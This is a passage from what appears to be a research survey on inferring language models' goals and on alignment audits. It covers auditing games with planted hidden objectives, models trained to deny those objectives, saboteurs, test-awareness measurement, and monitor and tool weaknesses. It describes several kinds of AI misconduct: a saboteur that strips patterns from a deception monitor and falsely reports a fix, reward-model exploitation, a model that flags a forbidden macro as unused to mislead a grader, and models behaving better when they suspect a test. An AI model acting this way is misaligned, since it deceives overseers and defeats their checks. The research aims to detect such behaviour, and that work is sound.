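An overseer can accept much of this and still want to know the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using goals as practical heuristics, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the method only in suitable settings. Chalmers adds that an account of the algorithm often predicts behaviour better, but a description in terms of goals can give reasons that people understand and reveal patterns that the algorithmic account misses.

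In practice, a description of a system's goal is tested by whether it predicts what the system does in situations other than those used to form the description. For the gem-seeking mouse, "go to the yellow thing" passed this test and "go to the line" failed it.

### Utilities fitted to choices

Mazeika and colleagues set out to describe everything a language model values in this way. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$. These give every pair of outcomes a score,

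$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}},$$

which the bell curve converts into a probability of choosing $x$. The researchers adjusted the averages and variances until these probabilities matched the model's choices as closely as possible. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the score is 0.6/0.6 = 1, and the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

Utility functions fit the preferences of larger models better. The largest models had cyclic preferences (preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$) in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

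The researchers also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the utilities the researchers had fitted directly. So an overseer might be able to read how a model ranks an outcome without asking it to choose. But like any probes, these might be responding to something that correlates with the ranking, such as how pleasant an outcome sounds.

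One criticism is that the forced choice creates some of these preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer that they had no preference or that the choice depended on the circumstances. When asked for their stated preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues partly guard against this by presenting each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent. But this doesn't help if a model would answer "it depends" if allowed.

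Consistency can also depend on the kind of question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models to estimate what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If someone would pay $200 for one hotel and $150 for another, a $50 payment should make them indifferent to swapping the first for the second. The models' answers often broke this rule, by too much to fit a single utility function. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so this doesn't directly contradict the results on their own preferences. But it shows that a model can give numbers that look like utilities without having a single consistent set of utilities.

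A more serious doubt is whether the fitted utilities predict anything besides more choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and found that the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used a test less like the original questions. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

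Entries written for an outcome that the model ranked highly won 51.2% of the time against entries written for one it ranked low. The margin of error included 50%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could have done better, since urging them to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. They did respond to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries beat those with no stated consequence only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this may be a trained reaction rather than a sign of a broader set of values.

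The fitted utilities therefore describe how these models answer questions about their preferences well, but they poorly predict what the models will work for. If the coding model's answers indicated a preference for high grades over useful programs, the overseer would still have to check whether that preference affected its code.

### Goals that belong to a character

A language model can also represent goals that aren't its own. Suppose it is continuing a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To write David convincingly, the model has to keep track of what he wants. An overseer who found "get the job" in the model's activations would be reading David's goal, not the model's.

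Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, apply this idea to AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. Models first learn to predict a vast range of text, and in doing so learn to simulate many kinds of character. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, which the researchers call the Assistant. On this account, the goals an overseer is looking for belong mainly to the Assistant, just as David's goals belong to David.

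The account explains why a model trained to insert security flaws into code that should have been safe also begins to express a desire to harm people. Someone who would insert such flaws is more likely to want to harm people, so the training makes the Assistant more like that sort of person. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broader change doesn't occur, presumably because following the instruction isn't evidence of a bad character. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls this change and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

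A model's stated goal may come from fiction. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a line about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. Marks, Lindsey and Olah find it extremely implausible that anything in its later training encouraged this.

Other evidence suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect text the model writes outside the Assistant character. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a task the Assistant likes, such as a probability problem, and one it dislikes, such as planning to poison a city's water. The model had to complete the user's sentence announcing the result. In one example, it chose the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The base model,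 which had not been trained as an assistant, was close to even across 50 versions of the test. Later training also creates some features that the base model lacked, although in one study these were less than 1% of the total.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe a range of views about what, besides the Assistant, might have goals. In the "operating system" view, the network merely runs the characters and has no goals of its own, so the coin result would be the Assistant's traits leaking into other text. In the "shoggoth" view, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and might one day stop. They think the evidence so far counts against the more extreme versions of both views but does not decide between them.

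An intermediate view, the "router" view, holds that training produces a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. A model trained to keep users engaged could learn to switch characters until it found one that the user liked. The system as a whole would then be pursuing engagement, though none of its characters had that goal. Similarly, a model trained to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics might answer questions about them as a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. This would mislead the user, but an overseer who searched that character for an intention to deceive would find none.

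If the Assistant accounts for most of a model's behaviour, the overseer's job is easier, because dangerous motives should be familiar ones, such as ambition or resentment, and the model should represent them much as it represents the same motives in people. But the researchers warn that representations carried over from human text may also be the easiest to interpret, in which case current methods would overstate how common such representations are. An overseer could test whether a preference for high grades belongs to the Assistant by repeating the grader tests on code that the model writes outside a conversation, as the coin test did with the user's sentence.

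### Failures without a goal

The coding model's bad function might also reflect no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far models' failures are consistent from one attempt to the next. They split the error on a task into two parts,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

and defined "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4. But its average answer is right, so all the error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1. Only the first model looks as if it might be aiming at the wrong thing.

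Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones even on the same question, so this wasn't only because hard questions need more reasoning. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

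The conclusion drew much criticism. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the research switches between this technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by the technical definition. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. In the comments on the first critique, the researchers agreed that they had studied only the consistency of errors across attempts, and that some of their writing had overstated what this meant for alignment. They maintained that the link between incoherence and task length was extremely robust. They also argued that deception would show up as bias, because a deceptive model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers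 didn't want.

That last reply works only if the deceptive model fails on the tasks in the experiment. A model that behaves well whenever it might be under test would make few errors there, and those could easily be random. Varied results are also compatible with a fixed goal, because a model can pursue the same goal in different ways, just as a burglar might try a different window every night.

The findings also don't make a grade-seeking model less of a concern. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for their test tasks were broadly right. They worry that when developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will come to dominate as models improve. A grader that accepts bad code is a clear case of rewarding the wrong thing.

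The method is still useful for checking whether there is a goal to explain. The overseer could have the coding model write the date function 30 times. If the model tailors the function to the visible tests in 28 of them, a goal is a reasonable explanation. If it does so in only two and makes unrelated mistakes in the rest, then finding the concept "grader" in those two runs is weak evidence about what the model generally optimises for.

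## Blind tests with planted objectives

When two auditors disagree about whether a coding model seeks high grades or makes honest mistakes, nobody can tell which auditor is right or whose methods work, because nobody knows what the model is optimising for. Researchers get around this by training a model to pursue an objective they have chosen, then asking people who don't know the objective to find it. They call a model with a planted flaw a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

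*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to do whatever it believed would get high scores from the reward models used in training. Marks and colleagues then had four teams conduct an alignment audit to find out whether the model had an objective its developers wouldn't want. The researchers counted a model as having an objective if it behaved as though it was pursuing that objective in many settings, including ones absent from its training. This definition doesn't require the model to represent the objective internally, so they checked the teams' answers against the model's training and behaviour, not against a known mechanism.

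### Planting the objective

Developers can train a model to behave in a particular way, but they can't directly choose why it does so. A model rewarded for putting chocolate in recipes may learn only that behaviour. Marks and colleagues therefore needed many behaviours that shared a single reason, and a way to check that the model had learned that reason.

The researchers first invented 52 biases that reward models might have. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes with chocolate and Python code with unconventional variable names, and they penalise advice to see a doctor. The researchers had a language model write abstracts, memos, chat logs and blog posts about these biases, many of them citing a fictional study from the University of Oxford. Training on these documents taught Haiku about the biases, but Haiku didn't yet exploit them. The researchers then trained it to exploit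 47 of them, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those biases.

After this training, the model also exploited the remaining five biases much more often, although nothing had rewarded it for doing so. One of these was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. In another test, the researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which announced a new bias, such as a fondness for blocks of code, and asked about a different article. The model was more likely to act on the bias if the article attributed it to reward models rather than to, say, mathematicians. Both effects were much weaker in models that had not read the original documents.

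Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) points out that the only thing connecting the 52 behaviours is the model's belief that reward models rate them highly. The held-out biases therefore distinguish a model that does what training rewarded from one that does whatever it believes reward models rate highly. They don't show whether the model wants high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else, which the auditors didn't have to determine.

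At first, the model sometimes admitted what it was doing. The researchers therefore made one of the 47 biases a strong dislike of answers that acknowledge flaws in training and added hostile questioning to the reinforcement learning. The finished model generally denied having any hidden goal.

### Four teams and one model

The teams had about three days. They began with an open-ended investigation, and the organisers would then tell them about the model's habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem. To win, a team had to attribute this habit to known errors in reward models and identify more than 90% of the biases.

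| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | Inspected features active on a sentence about concerning behaviour | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | Inspected features active on a list of the model's odd habits | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no SAEs | Searched the data for clues obtained by questioning the model | 6 | 10 |
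| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Never found them | 14+ | 70+ |

The training data included 4.5 million sequences of general text, of which about one in 10,000 came from the documents about biases. Finding these documents was the key step, because a team could then get the full list of biases by searching the data or asking the model about the Oxford study.

Team 1 was a single researcher in New York, who solved the problem before most colleagues in California were awake. The organisers then put everyone else in Team 2. The researcher had run the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through almost 200 of the most active features before finding one for reward-model bias. Each feature came with the training text that activated it most strongly, and for this feature that text included the documents.

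Team 2 started with a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film. Similar features led the team to 44 training examples in which the organisers had accidentally left a tag for a hidden scratchpad. The team uncovered more odd habits by starting the model's answers with this tag. It then listed the habits in a prompt, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt was for reward-model bias.

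Team 3 also wrote the start of the model's answers, including the words "I should remember not to mention". Over hundreds of attempts, the model mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. But the team found the documents by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", a name that the model writing the documents used too often. Marks and colleagues think this made little difference, because the team was about to search for "reward model" anyway.

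Team 4, researchers from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. They noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but without the data they couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model in each habit separately.

Team 3 had access to the weights but only conversed with the model, as Team 4 did. Access to the training data therefore seems to have mattered more than access to the model's internals. The teams also differed in size and experience, so we can't tell from one game how much each tool helped.

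### Whether the SAEs were more than a search engine

The SAEs in the game were trained on the same data as the model, including the documents, so Team 1 may have merely used them as a search engine to find incriminating text, without learning anything about the model's hidden knowledge.

Marks and colleagues tested this by searching the training data for passages similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence. They used a small, separate language model that had no access to the model under audit. One of the documents was the 20th closest match. So Team 1 could have won with a much simpler method, and its success isn't good evidence that the SAE revealed anything hidden in the model.

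The SAE did better when the auditor started from an example of the model's behaviour. The features active while the model writes an omelette recipe containing chocolate include some for reward-model bias, whereas searching for text similar to the recipe turns up other recipes. The researchers also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Across 100 ordinary questions, 83 features were active on it more than 90% of the time, and two of them were for reward-model bias. The researchers thought to look there only after noticing one of these features, so a blind auditor might not have thought of it.

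The researchers also strengthened and weakened features to see which affected the model's odd behaviours. The reward-model features had some of the largest effects, but not always in the expected direction. For some biases, strengthening the feature made the model less likely to exploit the bias, which the researchers couldn't explain. These results are evidence that the features influence the behaviour, but someone who knew only a feature's label would have predicted some of the effects wrongly.

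A stricter test uses an SAE trained without the documents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier work found that AI auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on the model's own data but failed with one trained on text that didn't include the documents. This supports the search-engine objection, at least for the way auditors have mostly used SAEs.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) partly address this in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and examined the model with a publicly available SAE trained on ordinary conversations. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn was also active when the model gave needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, and it responded to the documents about biases too. So the SAE had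 found a link between these habits without being trained on the documents. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor wouldn't have learned from its label what the link was. The researchers didn't run an auditing game and don't know whether the feature would have helped.

Some ways of questioning the model worked less well on the Llama replication. In the original experiment, asking the model to continue plain text about the assistant's strange behaviour revealed information about the biases 11.4% of the time, and asking it to write the user's side of the conversation did so 1.2% of the time. After training against hostile questions, the Llama version revealed almost nothing with either method. An auditor also can't rely on confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the ordinary Llama model, with no planted objective, 22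 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training. The model gave false confessions on four, including that it had a hidden objective.

### Automated auditors

A person can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI auditor can start afresh hundreds of times, so researchers can use it to measure how much a tool helps. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave an AI agent the original Haiku model along with tools for conversation, data analysis and interpretability. The agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Many runs failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

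Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability and semantic search were both key to winning this game. But they had used the same game while developing the agent, so its score may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model. The agents also struggled with things that people don't, such as keeping track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a person as much.

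In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with NLAs. They trained both the NLA and a new SAE on general text that excluded the documents about biases. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original study. The game's solution is public, so a newer auditor might have learned it in training.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no training data found the root cause 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, and found the behaviour described there as an instance of known reward-model biases.

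This improves on earlier tools, since success at this game had previously depended on access to the training data. But a single audit would still miss the objective about six times in seven. If runs succeeded independently 13% of the time, ten runs would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but the overseer would still have to tell the right report from the wrong ones.

The NLA had not trained on the documents, but it began as a copy of the model that had. When its text named the Oxford study, the information could therefore have come from the NLA's own weights as well as from the activation. The NLA for a commercial model would also start as a copy of that model. The source of the information hardly matters to an auditor looking for leads, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what the model was representing at a particular moment.

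Agents with access to all the training data also won more often with an NLA. But when they had only the general text, which contained the documents, they did well by searching it, and the NLA gave no benefit. They did better with this smaller collection than with all the data. With all the data, they tended to assume that the problem came from the later stages of training and looked mainly there. SAEs didn't reliably help in any of these conditions.

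NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. They mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already seen with the idea of reward-model bias. That connection is valuable to an overseer trying to infer an objective, but a habit that never appears during the audit could still go unnoticed.

The scores also depend on the grader, another language model that reads the agent's report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed its instructions because the earlier version gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change was reasonable, since an agent without access to the training data could hardly cite it, but it favoured the kind of evidence NLAs produce. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions until the grader agreed with them. They then used the same grader for every run, which makes comparisons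 within the study fairer, but its agreement on those 22 reports doesn't show how accurate it is on new ones. The auditor and its software also differed from the 2025 version, so the similar scores of 13% and 12% to 15% don't mean that the two agents were equally good.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A tool might work on the reward-model objective but fail on everything else. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One version flatters users, another secretly favours Russia's interests, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

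Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method trained them on evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. The four combinations of training produced 56 models. Before this second round of training, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on demonstrations to about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

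The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and it succeeded if a grader judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The table shows the average success rate for some of the tools.

| Added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
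| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, ran the audited model on all of them, and gave the auditor the results. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation.

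Tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were models trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession. The same tools lowered the rate by about 3.5 percentage points or slightly more on models with the stronger training. The tests did not include NLAs.

An SAE made a large difference in one case, where the auditor had to discover that a model was sceptical of AI regulation. Without extra tools, the auditor succeeded in only one of 16 runs. With the SAE, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about these subjects, and succeeded in eight. However, it succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two of the techniques that used a helper model.

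A tool can also reveal the right evidence without helping the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three reasons for it. First, the auditor may not use the tool. It never asked the model to continue plain text in two thirds of the runs where it could. Second, the tool may distract the auditor. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the auditor after false leads. Third, the auditor may not understand what it has found. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

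Some of this gap may be due to the limits of Haiku 4.5 rather than those of the tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of supporting software to matter less as agents improve. But their results suggest that a tool should not be judged only by whether its output contains the answer. A feature about programming competitions looks like a clear clue to someone who already knows that the model cheats at programming, but an auditor has to work out which of many features matters.

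AuditBench also differs slightly from the original game in that its auditors have to name a behaviour, such as flattery, but don't have to show that several behaviours have a common cause. In the game with NLAs, finding habits and finding their cause were separate achievements, and the NLA helped mainly with the cause. A tool's rank in AuditBench may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would help someone infer an objective.

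### Saboteurs that didn't hide

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues ran an easier test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026). They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, but did not train them to conceal it. They mixed these with two harmless versions and asked a researcher to say which were which. One saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI systems for signs of deception. It removed the patterns the program searched for and reported that it had fixed the problem.

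An automated agent first tested the five models in about 2,100 conversations each, and the researcher then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur at least a 97% chance of being one and each harmless model less than 50%. This is encouraging, but five models is a small sample, and tossing a coin for each would get all five right about 3% of the time.

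The agent's summary and average scores alone revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always noticed the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them. The harmless models also misbehaved more than ordinary Claude models, which made the averages harder to interpret. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded by itself if the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves less.

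The audit relied on what the models did and wrote, not on their activations. One saboteur's written reasoning mentioned its "hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic. Failure would have been alarming, but success doesn't show that the same audit would catch a model that sabotaged work subtly or behaved well whenever it recognised a test. Even in this easy case, the auditors missed some evidence, such as the plan to insert vulnerabilities that one of the saboteurs wrote when given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed".

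### Looking for what other models lack

Most features in a language model concern ordinary things such as grammar, cooking or the form of a conversation, and an auditor has to search through these for a suspicious one. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, tried to remove the ordinary features first. They trained one large dictionary of features on four models of similar size from different developers. They called this an atlas, and used it to reconstruct as much as possible of a fifth model's activations. What remains is

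$$r = h - Dz,$$

where $h$ is the fifth model's activation, $z$ lists the strengths of the atlas features on the same text, and $D$ translates those features into the fifth model's activations. They then trained a small SAE on the remainder $r$. If the model has an objective that the other four lack, the features for it should be easier to find there.

They planted three harmless objectives in each of two models, Mistral and Qwen: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. When they ranked the features in the remainder, a feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs they compared. On Mistral, the best relevant feature from an ordinary SAE ranked 12th, and one from a method that compares two models ranked ninth.

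Wu and Che also suppressed the six highest-ranked features while the models wrote, and the rate at which the models expressed the planted objectives fell from 100% to zero. On unrelated questions the rate was zero both before and after suppression, so that result is little evidence that the intervention had no side effects. Wu and Che acknowledge that suppression can make answers generic.

The ranking was also easier than a blind audit because Wu and Che already had examples of what they were looking for. They ranked each feature by how much more active it was in answers that expressed the objective than in answers that didn't. On Mistral, anyone who read a dozen features would have found the relevant one with any of the three methods. The atlas does shorten the search, which could matter when a model has thousands of candidate features and no one knows what to compare.

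Its other limitation is that an objective shared by all the reference models will look ordinary and won't appear in the remainder. For example, if common training methods tend to produce models that seek high grades, comparing such models with one another won't reveal that tendency.

### Whether planted objectives are representative

In all these studies, researchers plant the flaw they later look for, which may make it too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes only a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas an objective that arose over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely. Marks and colleagues add that their model's training data explained the objective in plain words. A developer can't expect a real model's training data to describe what is wrong with the model.

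Planted objectives may also be unrealistically hard to find. Marks and colleagues trained their model to deny its goal under hostile questioning, which developers don't normally do. They accept that this may be unrealistic, though a capable model with an unwanted goal might learn to hide it without such training.

Planting an objective can also damage a model in ways that affect the tools. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 small models that each followed a hidden rule for making a decision, such as when to buy a car. The original researchers had trained these models to answer only yes or no, and one model gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again by training on pairs of better and worse answers. On a scale where 100% means as good as, or indistinguishable from, the model before training,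 the originals scored 86% for general conversation and 47% for the naturalness of their reasoning. The new versions scored significantly higher on both.

The models whose general abilities improved most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens. In a separate set of 19 models with harmless quirks, the lens again worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. So planting a flaw crudely may make it harder to find. But the models trained on documents also had activations that revealed the subject of their training, which makes the flaw easier to find. These are correlations in models with only one or two billion parameters, and the effects could differ in larger ones.

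Wang and colleagues recommend training on preference pairs and then moving the model's weights partway back towards their original values. This keeps the model closer to one that somebody might release, but somewhat weakens the planted behaviour.

The training method can affect whether the model has the intended objective. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues replicated the reward-model experiment, Llama exploited the held-out biases after training on preference pairs, but not after training only to imitate high-scoring answers. Both models had practised the same kind of behaviour, but only the first showed evidence of the general objective. If the researchers had skipped the held-out test, they might have graded auditors against an objective that the second model didn't have.

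One response is to plant flaws using several training methods and see which results hold across them. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than ordinary conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which combination best resembles a future model with a real problem. These tests can therefore be used to compare tools on the same models, but their success rates don't estimate the chance that an audit would catch an objective no one planted.

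Researchers can also study behaviour that no one planted. Wu and Che's atlas revealed features in the ordinary Qwen model for emergency powers, media suspension and public order. Suppressing these features reduced the share of Qwen's social-issue answers that emphasised law and order from 100% to 42%. This shows that the features affected the answers, but no one has a complete list of Qwen's political tendencies, so Wu and Che couldn't measure how many they had missed.

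*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. It proposes measuring how much a tool improves an agent's predictions of what a model will do in counterfactual experiments, where researchers change something and observe the result. Anyone can find the true answer for any model by running the experiment. But the experiment shows only how the model behaves, and several objectives may fit that behaviour.

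## Use in release audits, monitoring and investigations

Nobody had deliberately planted an objective in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the researchers who audited it for Anthropic in 2025 had no known answer to check their findings against. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic considered it the company's most aligned model at the time. But the model was also unusually good at noticing tests, and a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched would get the same scores as one that always behaves well.

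Anthropic's researchers tried to separate the two by suppressing the model's representation of being in a test and running the tests again. In the simplest version, a researcher records the model's activations on a prompt that announces a test and on a matched prompt that doesn't, then subtracts the difference from the activations while the model runs. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

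When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, which suggests that its good record depended partly on recognising them. As in other steering experiments, this evidence is convincing only if steering with random directions of the same size doesn't cause a similar rise. Transformer reports that the researchers saw nothing malicious in the model's behaviour, since people also behave better when they think someone cares. They may be right about the model's motives, but an overseer deciding whether to release a model mostly wants to know how it behaves unobserved, so the difference matters even if its cause is benign.

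### Measuring awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Steering can lower a model's suspicion that it is being tested, but it doesn't measure how much suspicion a particular test arouses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to estimate this for Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

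To quantify such texts, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated an NLA description for each token. Another model then judged whether each description referred to a test, and one positive description was enough to count the whole transcript as showing test awareness. The judge had to count descriptions such as "this is a safety evaluation context" but not remarks that a question looked like an Indian chemistry exam, which describe only the format. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge 97% of the time.

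They applied this measure to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. The rate of written mentions exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test.

The researchers chose 5% because 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, its coding assistant, also counted as aware. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, which explains why their descriptions mentioned evaluations. With 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, so an evaluation that scored just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

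No one can look up what the model believed. The researchers instead changed things that should make it more or less suspicious, and checked whether the measure moved in the same direction:

- They compared evaluations with real use. Measured awareness was generally higher on the evaluations.
- They steered the model towards and away from awareness of being in a test. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose and fell accordingly, even where the model wrote nothing about tests.
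- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results support using the measure to compare evaluations, but not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test. A score of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. The score depends on how many descriptions the researchers read per transcript, and they chose 50 arbitrarily. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test in one description in 1,000, and these errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. With an error rate of one in 100, about 40% would.

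The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing. The model's responses were thousands of tokens long, and a random sample of 50 tokens usually missed the short passage where it voiced its suspicion. Even descriptions of tokens right next to that passage didn't mention the suspicion, so reading a few more tokens might not have helped.

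Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation takes fewer resources, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the NLA. A model that rereads the whole transcript may notice clues it missed at the time, whereas the NLA sees one activation at a time and so has less opportunity to work out something the model hadn't. A deceptive model may also lie about its suspicions.

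A model's awareness that it is being tested is a belief rather than an objective, and it can be harmless. Several of the 16 evaluations are well-known benchmarks, and the NLA texts sometimes included a benchmark's name, but a model that recognises a set of chemistry questions has little reason to answer them differently. Measuring test awareness is more useful for deciding how far to trust a good result on an alignment test. The overseer still has to steer the model to see whether its suspicion affected its behaviour.

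### The macro in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6, describes a training task that told the model to avoid macros, which are stored sequences of commands. The model used a macro anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. Nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader, but according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA texts contained explicit reasoning about a presumed grader and presented the variable as a trick to mislead it.

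The script alone shows that the model broke the instruction and made a false statement about it. It also suggests the motive, because a variable like this has little purpose except to reassure whoever reads the code. The NLA adds a specific account of who that reader was and what the model wanted them to think.

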